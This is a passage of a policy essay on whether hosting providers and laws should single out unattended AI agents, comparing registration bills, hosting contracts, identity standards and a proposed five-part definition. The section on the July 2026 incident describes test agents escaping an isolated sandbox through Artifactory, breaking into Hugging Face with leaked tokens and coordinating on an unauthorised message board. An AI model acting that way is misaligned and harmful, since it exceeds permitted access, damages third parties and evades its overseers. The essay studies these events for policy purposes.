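Under the draft, a company that offers such agents must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, before its agents use a platform's agent interface. The FTC may accept the company's own statement that it meets the requirements. The FTC or a recognised certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The agents must keep real-time records of their actions, and the FTC can deregister a company that breaks the rules. In return, platforms with more than 50 million American customers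 or subscribers must admit registered agents on fair terms, but they may turn away agents from unregistered companies.

The bill places these duties on platforms and agent companies, not on hosting providers, but rules for hosting could treat small operators the same way. The draft counts a user who runs an agent on their own behalf as an agent provider, so someone with a home-made agent on a rented server would have to register like a large company. The bill's central exchange, in which registration gives an agent a right of access it would otherwise lack, is harder to copy because a hosting customer can already rent a server and run an agent on it without declaring anything.

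Davis Wright Tremaine points to a related gap in the bill, which gives agents a separate "door" into each platform but does not deal with an agent that controls a user's browser and enters as the user. On a cloud service, an undeclared agent could likewise use a bare virtual machine as an ordinary customer would. A provider could reserve its best tools for declared agents, but it could not refuse undeclared ones unless it could recognise them some other way.

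The technical groundwork is also missing. The bill would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* notes that prerequisites such as privacy and security protections for agents' dealings with platforms are not yet in place.

### Operators who would not declare

The main objection to declaration is that the operators of the most concerning agents won't declare them. A person who rents a server to run an agent that commits fraud has no reason to declare the agent.

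Honest operators may also hesitate to declare their agents, because doing so has drawbacks as well as benefits. Lee and Elmore argue that openness should reduce friction with the sites that want an agent's visits. Yet Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* reports that, from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default settings for new domains block the "Agent" class on pages that carry advertising. Verification once brought access by default, but now it only confirms a bot's identity. Bryan Becker, who wrote Cloudflare's delegation proposal, warns in Biometric Update's account that if agents that follow the rules get too little access, users will switch to agents that ignore the rules. A hosting rule that gave declared agents extra duties and nothing in return would create the same temptation.

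It is unclear how many agents identify themselves today. According to Biometric Update, Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has passed 800 entries and grows by around 50 applications a week. But the directory counts services, not the share of agents that identify themselves. Its single entry for ChatGPT agent covers everyone who uses it, and it also lists crawlers. Lee and Elmore add that the directory can now include badly behaved bots, so an entry does not always mean that the operator declared the bot. There is no figure for the total number of agents either. Rijo notes that Cloudflare's proposal gives no figure for current agent traffic, and its estimate that bots produce more than half of internet traffic covers every kind of bot. Job C, which contacts only a model, would not be counted in any of these figures.

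Supporters of declaration have two replies to the objection. The first is that a declaration rule makes concealment itself a breach. Suppose job C's operator has stated that no model chooses actions on the server, and the job then damages somebody else's system. Without the rule, the provider may face a long argument about who caused the damage and whether the contract forbade it. With the rule, the program on the disk is enough to prove the statement false. The rule should influence a business that wants to keep its account, and would probably influence a careless operator more than a criminal one. It does little to deter someone who pays with a stolen card and expects to lose the server within a week. It also takes effect only after something has drawn attention to the machine, unless the provider checks declarations in advance.

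The other reply is that declaration shrinks the group left to examine, but the reduction may be small. Suppose that 100,000 workloads on a provider's machines contact a model API, that 20,000 of them are agents, and that operators declare 18,000 of those agents. The provider still has 82,000 workloads to examine, 18 per cent fewer than before. The 2,000 undeclared agents make up about 2.4 per cent of these, up from 2 per cent of the original group, so declaration has made them only slightly easier to find.

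The reply works better if every customer that uses a model has to answer, including those who run jobs like B. The provider could then look for contradictions, such as a workload that keeps starting shells after a model responds even though its operator declared fixed steps. The provider could also test its detectors on the declared agents, although hidden agents may behave differently.

Cloudflare, too, supplements declaration with a detector, called Precursor, which follows cursor movements and other behaviour throughout a visit to a website. Lee and Elmore counted 206 million evaluations in 24 hours, across 73,438 sites and other zones on Cloudflare's network. Precursor looks for behaviour that no human would produce, which is a sensible way to catch undeclared bots among human visitors. A hosting provider cannot use this method to tell an agent from a backup script, because neither is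 human and the script has no cursor to follow.

Declaration also works only if the operator knows where the agent is running. When he presented his bill, Warner cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attackers were OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. OpenAI could truthfully have declared the test to whoever hosted it, but that declaration would not have covered the machines the agents broke into.

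## The view that agents need no category of their own

A port scan, in which a program tries a machine's network ports one after another to find a way in, is equally unwelcome whether an agent, a script or a person started it. The same is true of break-ins, spam and jobs that hog a shared server. A provider can write rules against these harms that apply to every customer. It would need to know whether one of four identical servers is attacking somebody, but not which of them is running job C.

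Rules about conduct also outlast particular technologies. A ban on unauthorised scanning covered scripts before language models could run shell commands, and it will cover whatever replaces the agent loop. A rule about agents has to define them, and developers can change how they build agents faster than lawmakers can revise the definition. Conduct rules also give operators no reason to disguise an agent as a script, since both have to meet the same standard.

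### What providers already forbid

Hosting contracts already contain such rules. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of the American cloud company DigitalOcean, last updated in March 2026, forbids customers to scan or enter other people's systems without permission, overload a network, send unsolicited bulk email or take a disproportionate share of a shared machine. These bans apply whatever kind of software the customer runs.

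DigitalOcean holds the customer responsible for anyone who uses the account, with or without permission, and may suspend an account even if the violation was unintentional. A rule that required intent would be hard to apply to agents. Job C's operator could honestly say that nobody told the model to scan anything, and Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the July intrusion, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

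DigitalOcean does single out some kinds of software. Customers need written permission to mine cryptocurrency, and they may not run open proxies or Tor exit nodes, both of which relay strangers' traffic. These restrictions apply even if nobody has complained. So providers will create a category for a workload if they expect enough trouble from it, and nothing in current practice rules out doing the same for agents. But DigitalOcean can turn miners away without losing much business, whereas it sells hosting for agents.

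The policy also allows DigitalOcean to investigate suspected violations but does not require it to. A law based on conduct would therefore have to add a duty, such as answering complaints within a fixed time. Providers could meet this duty more easily than a duty to find agents, because a complaint normally identifies the server and what it did.

### Contracts written for agents

Cloudways, DigitalOcean's managed-hosting business, sells a managed runtime where customers can run either of two open-source agent programs, OpenClaw or Hermes. Its terms of 13 October 2026 make the customer solely responsible for everything the agent does, "whether autonomous or triggered". This removes the main reason to ask whether anyone was present. If job C and job D both ran there and deleted the wrong files, their operators would be equally responsible.

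Cloudways also requires oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. The customer must give clear instructions, set limits, grant only the permissions the agent needs, and review its actions and communications. The terms don't specify when the review must happen. If the worst an agent can do is restart a web server, reading its log the next morning might be enough, while an agent that can delete a customer database might need approval before each command. This flexible standard can suit both cases better than a line between attended and unattended agents, but it is harder to apply because an operator may learn only after an accident that the review came too late.

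Cloudways does not monitor the data that passes through an agent or assess whether a use is appropriate. It also warns customers that the behavioural limits in its own instruction templates are only guidance and that an agent may not follow them. The oversight clause therefore mostly determines who bears any loss.

Runaway spending shows the limits of relying on the host. Cloudways customers bring their own key for a model API, and the model company bills them directly, including for what Cloudways calls "runaway workflows". Cloudways can't see that bill, so it couldn't enforce a rule about spending, although the model provider could. Cloudways can still suspend a customer's instance without warning if the instance poses an active security risk to the platform, and it can disable agent features if it reasonably suspects misuse.

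Another company, hosting.com, covers resource use by AI and other automation in a single rule. Its *Acceptable Usage Policy* of May 2026 forbids excessive loads from "automated systems, scripts, bots, or AI-driven processes". Elsewhere, the policy does separate AI from other software. Customers must ensure appropriate human oversight of AI-generated outputs and actions, particularly those that may affect third parties, and must add independent verification in areas such as medicine and finance.

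hosting.com can apply that clause without knowing whether a job is unattended. It would cover job B, whose model writes an email, as well as jobs C and D. Using AI is a broader category than being an agent, and it is easier for a provider to detect, because a connection to a model API is often enough evidence. But the clause applies where the company's services "include or enable" AI, so it may not cover a customer who installs a home-made agent on an ordinary server.

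One of DigitalOcean's own oversight rules applies to certain decisions instead. Customers may not use AI to make fully automated decisions about people in areas such as employment, credit and housing without appropriate human oversight. Somebody still has to judge whether a person was involved, but only in those cases. Under this rule, nobody has to make that judgment about Job C, even if it repairs a web server every night.

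### Purpose and verification on websites

Brent Maynard of Akamai, which filters traffic for websites, reached a similar position in October 2026. He argued that sites should base their rules for automated traffic on its purpose and how far they can verify it, regardless of whether it counts as agent traffic.

Maynard objects both to blocking all agents and to exempting recognised ones from checks. Blocking them also turns away the customers who sent them. Shops usually recognise agents by a pattern of headers and behaviour, so a malicious bot that copies the pattern gets the same exemption. Maynard would let automated visitors browse the catalogue but assess every attempt to pay.

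His examples from banking show the choice. JPMorgan keeps external agents out of retail accounts, so the ban is only as effective as the bank's ability to spot agents. Bank of America requires human approval before money leaves an account. If it applied that rule to every transfer, it would not need to spot agents.

Maynard was writing about websites, and Akamai sells the tools his approach calls for. The approach also depends on information that a hosting provider often lacks. A shop can see whether a visitor has asked for a product page or the checkout, but the provider that rents out the agent's server sees an encrypted connection to the shop in either case. Purpose matters less for port scans and floods of traffic, which are visible from outside the machine, but a fraudulent purchase looks like any other. Maynard does keep the agent label. He asks sites to record which agents declared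 themselves and which the site inferred from behaviour, but he doesn't use the label to decide what a visitor may do.

### Agents as workloads in identity standards

Treating agents as workloads is practical for engineers who write identity standards because they already have a system for giving workloads identities. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines agents under the heading "Agents are workloads". It describes an agent as a workload that interacts repeatedly with a language model and a set of tools until it reaches a stopping condition. A person or a system, such as a batch job, may start the agent. The draft has no separate type for an agent that nobody watches.

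Under Kasselman and colleagues' scheme, the platform checks properties of the running program, such as where it was deployed, and issues credentials that soon expire, so nobody has to register each copy by hand. They work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version, which is still a working document. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), an earlier draft from Huawei, also starts from workload identity but aims to give agents independent identities.

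This supports using the same identity system for agents and scripts, but it doesn't show that the same rules should cover both. Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model never have access to the agent's credentials, because hostile text could make it reveal them. That rule would make no sense for a backup script. To follow it, the developer has to know that the program contains a model, which the developer always does, but the provider doesn't have to know.

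The draft also does not cover the hard problem of how a person or program should turn an agent's task, usually given in ordinary language, into a list of permissions. The list is short for job A, which only reads one database and writes to one storage location, but an instruction such as "Find the fault and repair it" does not specify which permissions the agent needs.

### How agents differ from other short-lived jobs

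Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that existing controls fit agents badly because companies built those controls for human users and long-running services. They say agents are short-lived, choose their actions at run time, and have to be discovered because anyone who can call an API can create one. Both authors work at Aurite AI, which is testing an agent control system with a few customers, and they present the paper as design reasoning, not as an evaluation.

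Event-triggered functions and build containers can be as short-lived as agents, so a short life does not separate agents from ordinary cloud jobs. Oswal and Cadeddu instead compare an agent with a service that runs for months. A control that requires a person to register each copy would fail for agents, functions and build containers alike. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that workload identity fits agents "far better" than accounts made for people, and they build their own system on it.

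Ordinary automated workloads also need to be discovered, since a script in a cron table can go unreported just as an agent can. Oswal and Cadeddu are right that controls covering only declared agents miss the ones that matter most, but they haven't shown how to find undeclared agents. Their tool for listing a company's agents is a tested library that their running system doesn't yet call.

Choosing actions at run time is a real difference, and it separates job C from job A. The closest ordinary job is a software build, which runs code that the operator may never have read, but a programmer wrote that code beforehand. In one of Oswal and Cadeddu's examples, an agent sends an email after the model chooses the recipient and writes the text, neither of which was in the code even as a possibility.

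Hood bases his distinction in *What is an AI Agent?* entirely on this. He says workloads handle tasks known at deployment, while agents handle tasks that emerge later. He promotes a protocol that competes with the workload approach, so he has a stake in the answer. Yet he guesses that perhaps 75 per cent of products sold as AI agents are scripts with a model added, and he accepts that the IETF drafts describe those correctly. If he is even roughly right, a provider that relied on product names would label many jobs like B as agents.

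When a program chooses its actions at run time, reading its code in advance is much less useful, so checking each action as it happens becomes more valuable. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the agent's program asks a policy service for permission before acting, and the service refuses any action that the customer has not defined and allowed. A backup script could go through the same check. Oswal and Cadeddu say that simpler safeguards are enough when a program's actions are few, fixed and known in advance, provided that no outside party is involved or needs proof of what the program did. Those conditions concern what the program can do and whom it deals with, so they would work without the word "agent".

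A provider could not easily impose the system on a bare server, because the agent's program has to send the requests and each workload needs a companion program to obtain its credentials. Oswal and Cadeddu call the need for a companion program the biggest obstacle to adoption they have met.

### What gave OpenAI's agents away

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the best-documented case of agents doing what providers forbid. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, inside containers that were supposed to have no direct internet access. The agents could reach Artifactory, a store of software packages, and escaped through flaws in it. The table combines OpenAI's August technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also includes an earlier incident in which agents took over Artifactory.

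| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | Trace | Was it known to be an agent? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | A sweep of network ports | Yes, after staff traced it to ExploitGym | Staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI | Artifactory had stopped working under heavy use | Yes | OpenAI took it offline and resumed testing on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face | Several security signals that pointed to one intrusion | Yes, by 16 July, but not whose it was | Hugging Face rebuilt machines and replaced credentials |
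| 19 July | OpenAI | Unusual identity-related requests | Yes, after staff traced them to ExploitGym | OpenAI stopped the tests |

Each alert came from behaviour that would have been suspicious in any program. Elastic, a security company, calls the route into Hugging Face "familiar" and says its existing rules watch for each kind of behaviour involved. Elastic sells those rules and matched them to the attack afterwards, so the match doesn't prove they would have raised the alarm in time. Hugging Face needed a language model to separate the meaningful signals from the daily noise.

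Speed alone would not have identified the intruder as an agent. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces part of Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. That averages fewer than three a minute, which any script could match.

OpenAI staff already knew on 27 June that an agent was sweeping ports and which test it belonged to, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. Knowing the source may even have made the alert look harmless, because an agent told to find security flaws is expected to scan. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Stopping the test on 27 June, eleven days before agents reached the internet, might not have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI blocked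 the first flaw in early July and the agents found another.

This is also a problem for the conduct view, because the same port sweep can be an attack or an authorised test, and somebody has to decide which. OpenAI's staff saw the forbidden conduct, explained it and let it continue.

The label would not have revealed how the agents were working together either. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents, in separate sandboxes, that used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. All of them were known to be agents, but by OpenAI's own account, its incident response leaders had missed the importance of the messages.

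A label identifying agents would have helped Hugging Face little. The agents used login tokens that real users had accidentally exposed, and the malicious code then ran inside Hugging Face's own data-processing jobs, which are ordinary workloads. The intrusion continued over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that a faster response would have helped more than knowing what kind of software it faced.

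Knowing who the operator was would have helped more. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer. The two companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI only on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face reported that it had found an OpenAI server name in its own investigation. A reliable way to trace traffic to the responsible company could have saved several days, and would be just as useful against a runaway script.

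The part of the incident closest to ordinary hosting took place at Modal, a company that rents out computing. One agent broke into a customer's application that required no login, then used the customer's container to relay requests and pass on results. Modal says its platform's isolation held. No declaration by the customer would have covered the intruder. At most, a provider could have noticed that the container had started sending traffic through temporary tunnels and public text-sharing sites.

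### Acting before anything goes wrong

A rule about conduct takes effect only once the conduct has begun, which may be too late. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Supporters of a separate category can reply that providers could take precautions earlier if they knew which jobs were agents.

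Some precautions do require knowing that a program is an agent. OpenAI offers a mode in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier tool calls before they run. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A backup script makes no tool calls, so the second model would have nothing to review. But the operator who switches this mode on already knows that the program is an agent, and a provider that rents out a bare server can't see the tool calls.

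Most precautions a provider can take apply to every customer. hosting.com passes all outgoing email through a spam filter and may limit how much a customer sends, regardless of what wrote the messages. A provider could also cap how many unfamiliar machines a new server may contact per hour until the customer asks for a higher limit. None of the four jobs would come near the cap. A search crawler would, so protecting against agents this way would require some ordinary customers to ask for a higher limit.

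A fixed limit is weaker against an agent than against a script. A script whose connection is blocked will usually fail the same way every night. When OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's access to the internet, the agent got out through Artifactory. A provider that sees a workload try one forbidden route after another should probably stop the workload rather than rely on the next barrier, and it can do that without deciding whether the workload is an agent.

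Conduct rules help least when the damage stays inside the customer's own account. Job C could delete its owner's only copy of a database without scanning, spamming or breaking into anything, so no provider would have a violation to act on. Cloudways leaves that loss with the customer, as it would if a faulty backup script had caused it. Anyone who wants providers to prevent such losses has to explain why providers should protect customers from their own agents when they don't protect them from their own scripts. The best available reason is that the owner could not have checked the agent's commands in advance.

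## Whether "unattended agent" can be defined

A rule to protect owners from commands they could not have checked in advance must specify which programs it covers. "Unattended agent" combines two tests, one about how a program chooses its actions and one about what people do while it runs. A program can pass one and fail the other. Job A runs unattended but is not an agent, and job D is an agent whose engineer approves every command.

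### What existing definitions of an agent cover

US law provides little basis for a definition. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, finds that few US laws or court decisions refer explicitly to AI agents. The E-SIGN Act of 2000, a federal law on electronic signatures, uses an older term, "electronic agent", which includes any "automated means used independently to initiate an action" (quoted in Baker McKenzie, 2026). Job A fits those words because it starts a copy every night without help.

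That breadth suits contract law. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by another law firm, Dickinson Wright, explains that nearly every state has a similar law, under which an electronic agent's order can bind a company even if no human reviewed it. A supplier needs that protection whether a script or a model placed the order. But a duty that exists because nobody could foresee a program's commands needs a narrower term.

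The word "agent" alone doesn't help either, because it already has a legal meaning. According to Dickinson Wright, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent.

The AI LEAD Act, a product-liability bill from September 2025, uses the term "artificial intelligence system" and is about as broad as the E-SIGN Act. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, it covers software that makes or assists decisions, including by "algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)". A backup script that deletes the oldest copy when the disk is nearly full arguably qualifies.

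On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill specifically about agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that it would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack but failed to take reasonable safeguards.

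MeriTalk does not give the bill's definition of an agent, but the bill's purpose suggests where the boundary would matter. Dickinson Wright notes that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. If job A attacked another computer, somebody would normally have written the attack into its code, but perhaps nobody would have intended an attack by job C. According to MeriTalk, liability would not depend on whether a person was present, so the bill could also apply to job D's operator. The engineer's approval of the command would then be evidence of what she knew.

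Contracts can refer to agents without much depending on the definition. Google Cloud's acceptable use policy applies to "AI Agents (as defined in the applicable Service Specific Terms)", but its bans on malware, spam and unauthorised access cover all the services it governs. If job C sent spam, the customer would be violating the policy whether or not the job counted as an agent.

Technical definitions are narrower. Canale and Soulis based their three-part test (a model, a loop and tools) on behaviour so that it would cover both home-made scripts and commercial coding assistants. The internet-standards draft that treats agents as workloads uses a similar test.

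A Congressional Internet Caucus panel on 13 October gave a looser definition. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that the panel described an agent as a system that can act autonomously, in which a model decides what to do and the surrounding software interacts with outside systems. The table applies these definitions to the four jobs.

| Definition | Job A: backup | Job B: fixed summary | Job C: unattended repair | Job D: repair with approval |
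|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-SIGN Act: automated means that initiates an action independently | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| AI LEAD Act: software that makes or assists decisions by any computational method | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caucus panel: acts autonomously, with a model making decisions | No | Probably not | Yes | Doubtful |
| Canale and Soulis: model, loop and tools | No | No | Yes | Yes |
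| Internet-standards draft: repeated interaction with a model and tools | No | No | Yes | Yes |

It is doubtful whether Job D meets the panel's definition, because "act autonomously" doesn't distinguish between choosing an action and approving it. Other common definitions are hard to check against the code. Tech Policy Press quotes one in which agents "set and update goals". Job C's operator sets its goal, but nobody could tell from the code whether the model's decision to free some disk space counts as a new goal. It is easier to check what the program does with the model's output.

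### Where a fixed program ends and an agent begins

Job B reaches a model and has a tool for sending email, so Canale and Soulis's definition excludes it only because it lacks a loop. But many ordinary programs have loops, including the one that sorts support tickets. Read literally, the definition covers that program's loop because it turns the model's output into actions, even though a programmer listed every possible category beforehand.

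A program can also be risky without a loop. Suppose job B's author tells the model to end its summary with "restart" or "leave", and has the script restart the web server if the word is "restart". The model now chooses an action, but anyone reading the code can see that the worst result is a needless restart. If the author instead tells the model to end with a command, and the script runs it, the script could delete the database, even though it still calls the model only once and has no loop.

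The important difference between these two scripts is whether the code lists the options the model can choose from. A drafter could adapt wording from a draft AI bill published by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which defines a chatbot partly as producing responses "not fully predetermined by the developer or operator". Job B's summary meets that test, because nobody wrote the text in advance. Applied to actions instead of text, the test would cover the script that runs any command but exclude job B and the restart-or-leave script.

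Text can be part of an action, though. In job B, the code fixes the email's recipient and the model writes the body. If the model also picked the recipient, it could send the log to a stranger. A drafter therefore has to distinguish text that people will only read from text that determines a command, a file, an address or an amount.

### Five meanings of "unattended"

"Unattended" has at least five plausible meanings, which give different results for jobs C and D. The periods in the table are examples.

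| Meaning | Test | Who could observe it | Job C | Job D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody started this run | A schedule, an event or another program started it | The provider if it runs the scheduler, otherwise the operator | Unattended | Unattended |
| Nobody approves individual actions | The program can act without a person accepting that action | The operator | Unattended | Attended |
| Nobody is watching | No person follows the activity as it happens | Nobody reliably | Unattended | Attended while the engineer is looking |
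| Nobody could step in within 15 minutes | After an unannounced test alert, no person stops the agent in that time | The operator, or a provider that runs the test | Depends on who is on call | Attended if the engineer can also stop a running command |
| No human input for an hour | An hour has passed since a person last gave the agent input | The operator | Depends on when the clock starts | Attended while approvals keep arriving |

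How a run started is comparatively easy to record but shows little about whether anyone is watching it. Under this definition, all four jobs would be unattended because cron starts them. If an engineer typed a command on Monday to start a week-long run, the whole week would count as attended, even if she went on holiday on Tuesday.

Approval separates job C from job D and lets a person stop a bad command before it runs, but people may approve commands without reading them. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, warned a Senate subcommittee that agents often do too much, too quickly, for detailed human supervision. After the July intrusion into Hugging Face, the company recovered roughly 17,600 actions from four and a half days. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 49 hours to check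 them.

An engineer facing that many requests might well approve them all unread, and job D would still count as attended. The definition could require each command to stay on her screen for a minimum time, but she could wait without reading it. The operator could instead test her attention by showing her an obviously harmful command, which the program would never run, and seeing whether she rejected it. But whether job D counted as attended would then depend on her performance that night as well as on the software.

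Dickinson Wright is referring to watching when it describes agents that run for hours "without a human looking over their shoulder". An operator can record that a monitoring page was open, but not that anybody was looking at it. Watching also does not guarantee a response. In June, OpenAI's staff saw an agent sweeping ports and let it continue. According to Krishnan, Painter added that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. An operator could therefore meet a rule that required only "monitoring" without involving anyone, so the drafter would have to add "by a person".

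The ability to step in is the only one of the five that a provider could test on any rented machine without looking inside. The provider could send an alert to the customer's emergency contact at a random hour and time the response. The rule would have to exclude the provider's own staff, because they can always switch the server off and counting them would make every workload attended. The person who responds would also need to be able to stop the agent.

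No single response time suits every case. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took hours to gain administrator-level access, so someone who responded within 15 minutes of an early alert might have stopped them, but Job C could delete a database in seconds. The test also measures how well the operator has organised its staff, and the operator of a backup script could pass or fail it in the same way.

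A limit on time without human input is easy to get wrong, even though it looks objective. If the clock starts when the run does, job C, which finishes in four minutes, can never become unattended under a one-hour limit. If the clock starts at the last human input before the run, job C is unattended from its first second. A program could also reset the clock by sending the agent the word "continue" every fifty minutes, and the company serving the model could not reliably tell that nobody had typed it. On a quiet night, job D would have no commands for the engineer to approve, so it would become unattended after an hour in which it had done nothing.

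### A draft definition

A rule about commands that nobody could check in advance should rely on approval, the last point at which a person can stop a command before it runs. The ability to step in fits better as a duty than as part of the definition. If the definition covered only agents with nobody on call, an operator could escape every other duty by putting someone on call.

Under the following draft, an unattended AI agent is a program, or several programs that one operator runs together, that meets all five conditions:

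1. It uses the output of a language model, wherever that model runs.
2. During a run, the output determines which action the program takes, or supplies a detail such as the command, file, recipient or amount. Text that the program only stores, or delivers for people to read at a destination fixed in its code, does not count.
3. The program's code and settings do not list every action, with its details, that the output can cause.
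4. At least one of the possible actions changes data or settings, starts or stops a program, spends money, or contacts a machine other than the one that runs the model.
5. The program can take such an action without a natural person first seeing that specific action and accepting it.

Job C meets all five conditions. The next table lists what each condition excludes and who can tell whether a program meets it.

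| Condition | What it excludes | Who can tell |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uses a model | Job A, and most builds and crawlers | Often the provider, from connections or a rented GPU |
| 2. Output determines an action | Job B and translation programs | The operator, and partly a model provider that may read tool calls |
| 3. No complete list of actions | The ticket sorter and the restart-or-leave script | Someone with the code and settings |
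| 4. Action has an effect | An agent that only reads local files and answers questions | The operator, and the provider for permissions it manages |
| 5. No approval needed | Job D | The operator |

The phrase "for people to read" in condition 2 closes a loophole, because a program can send text to a database at a fixed address, and that text may be an instruction to delete a table. Another loophole is that one program could save the model's reply in a file and a second program could run it. The draft therefore treats programs that one operator runs together as a single agent.

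Condition 3 leaves out some programs that most engineers would call agents. An example is a loop in which the model can only restart the server, clear a temporary folder or call an engineer. The model could restart the server forty times in a night, but someone reading the code could foresee that and add a limit.

Condition 4 resembles the proposal in *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, a Common Dreams opinion article, to base safeguards on an agent's powers. A program that summarises a memo would face lighter rules than one that can log in to live systems, run code or make purchases. The article argues that "authority is easier to observe" than model labels or benchmark scores. That is true of permissions the provider manages, such as access to its storage service. But permission to delete a local file on a virtual machine is set inside the machine, so it is harder for the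 provider to observe. The other conditions are also still needed, because jobs A and C may both have permission to delete old files.

Contact with other machines is the most debatable part of condition 4. It makes the definition cover a chat service whose model chooses web pages to open while a user waits for an answer, and few people would call that service unattended. Leaving out such contact would exclude the chat service, but it could also exclude an agent that scans strangers' computers for weaknesses, because that agent may do nothing except contact other machines.

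Conditions 3 and 5 depend on what the program can do, not on what it did on a particular run, so job C is still an unattended agent on a night when the log contains no fault. An operator can therefore classify a job when setting it up, but a later change of settings can reverse the classification. If job D's engineer switches off the approval prompt, for example, job D becomes an unattended agent like job C.

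### Hard cases for the draft

Under the draft, job D stays out of the category even if the engineer approves every command unread, provided that her screen showed each one in full. Condition 5 requires her to see and accept a command, not to understand it. An auditor can check a log of approvals, but testing her understanding would mean reconstructing what she was thinking at 02:00. A company could therefore avoid the rule by paying someone to tap "approve" all night. Planted test commands could expose this, but they would work better as a separate duty.

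The week-long run is an unattended agent from the start, because the engineer approved a task on Monday but not the commands that followed. It would still count as unattended if she watched every command from her desk with the approval prompt switched off, because she would see a deletion only as it happened.

When one agent starts another, a person may have approved only the start. Suppose job D's model proposes a command that launches a second agent to clean up the disk, and the engineer accepts it. She has not seen the second agent's later commands, so that agent is unattended unless they also go to her for approval. Approval by the first agent would not count, because condition 5 requires a natural person.

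The draft works less well for what agents create. Canale and Soulis point out that agents produce scripts, scheduled tasks and tool servers that nobody has authorised, some of which are themselves agents. If job C writes a clean-up script and adds it to the cron table, the script follows fixed steps without using a model. It is therefore an ordinary automated workload, even though no person wrote it and perhaps none has read it.

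It would probably be better to make the operator of job C responsible for what the agent installs than to extend the definition to every script an agent has written. A drafter could count such a script as part of the agent until a person has reviewed it, but applying that rule would mean finding out who wrote each program on a server, and an agent would often have been involved. Canale and Soulis cite an estimate that between 22.2 and 28.7 per cent of 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, already use coding agents.

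### Clear wording that a provider cannot apply

A definition is clear if two competent people with the same facts reach the same answer. Given the code and settings of the four jobs, two engineers would probably agree that only job C meets the draft definition. They might disagree about condition 3 if a program let the model choose from thousands of listed actions, because a list that nobody could realistically read offers little protection.

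A provider that rents out a bare virtual machine doesn't have the code or the settings, so although it can often establish condition 1 from a connection to a model API, it has little evidence about the other four. Better access doesn't fully solve the problem. Canale and Soulis could inspect the computer itself, but their detector's rule for probable agents requires a shell, so it misses agents that meet their definition but never start one.

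Even the operator's knowledge may be spread across several parties. Dickinson Wright describes a chain that includes the model's developer, the product's vendor, the business that runs the agent and the employee who launches it. For a purchased agent, only the vendor may know whether the code lists every action, and only the employee who chose the settings may know whether anyone has to approve those actions. The business would have to ask both to answer a provider's question truthfully.

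Courts regularly use documents and witnesses to establish, after the fact, things hidden from outsiders, such as what a person intended. A court hearing a case under the AI Agent Accountability Act would start from a known hacking incident and could examine the program, its logs and any record of approvals. A provider deciding whether a new server runs an unattended agent has no such incident, and can demand those records only if its contract gives it the right.

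This difference affects who can carry out a duty based on the definition. Lawmakers could require operators to classify their own programs under the five conditions, and require providers to request and record those classifications. If providers had to classify every server themselves, they would have to replace most of the conditions with something they can observe, such as a connection to a model API. That substitute would cover jobs B and D as well as job C.

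## How existing rules define automation without a person

Lawmakers, courts and software companies have already had to decide when a machine is acting without a person. They did so for office robots, share trading, marketing calls, credit scores and subscriptions to language models. Some of their definitions have lasted for years, which suggests people can draw such a line, but each definition depends on something different.

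### Licences for software robots

Many companies use software robots for repetitive office work, such as copying figures from invoices into an accounting system. These robots operate ordinary programs through their menus and forms, as a clerk would. Microsoft and UiPath sell such robots, with separate licenses for attended and unattended ones.

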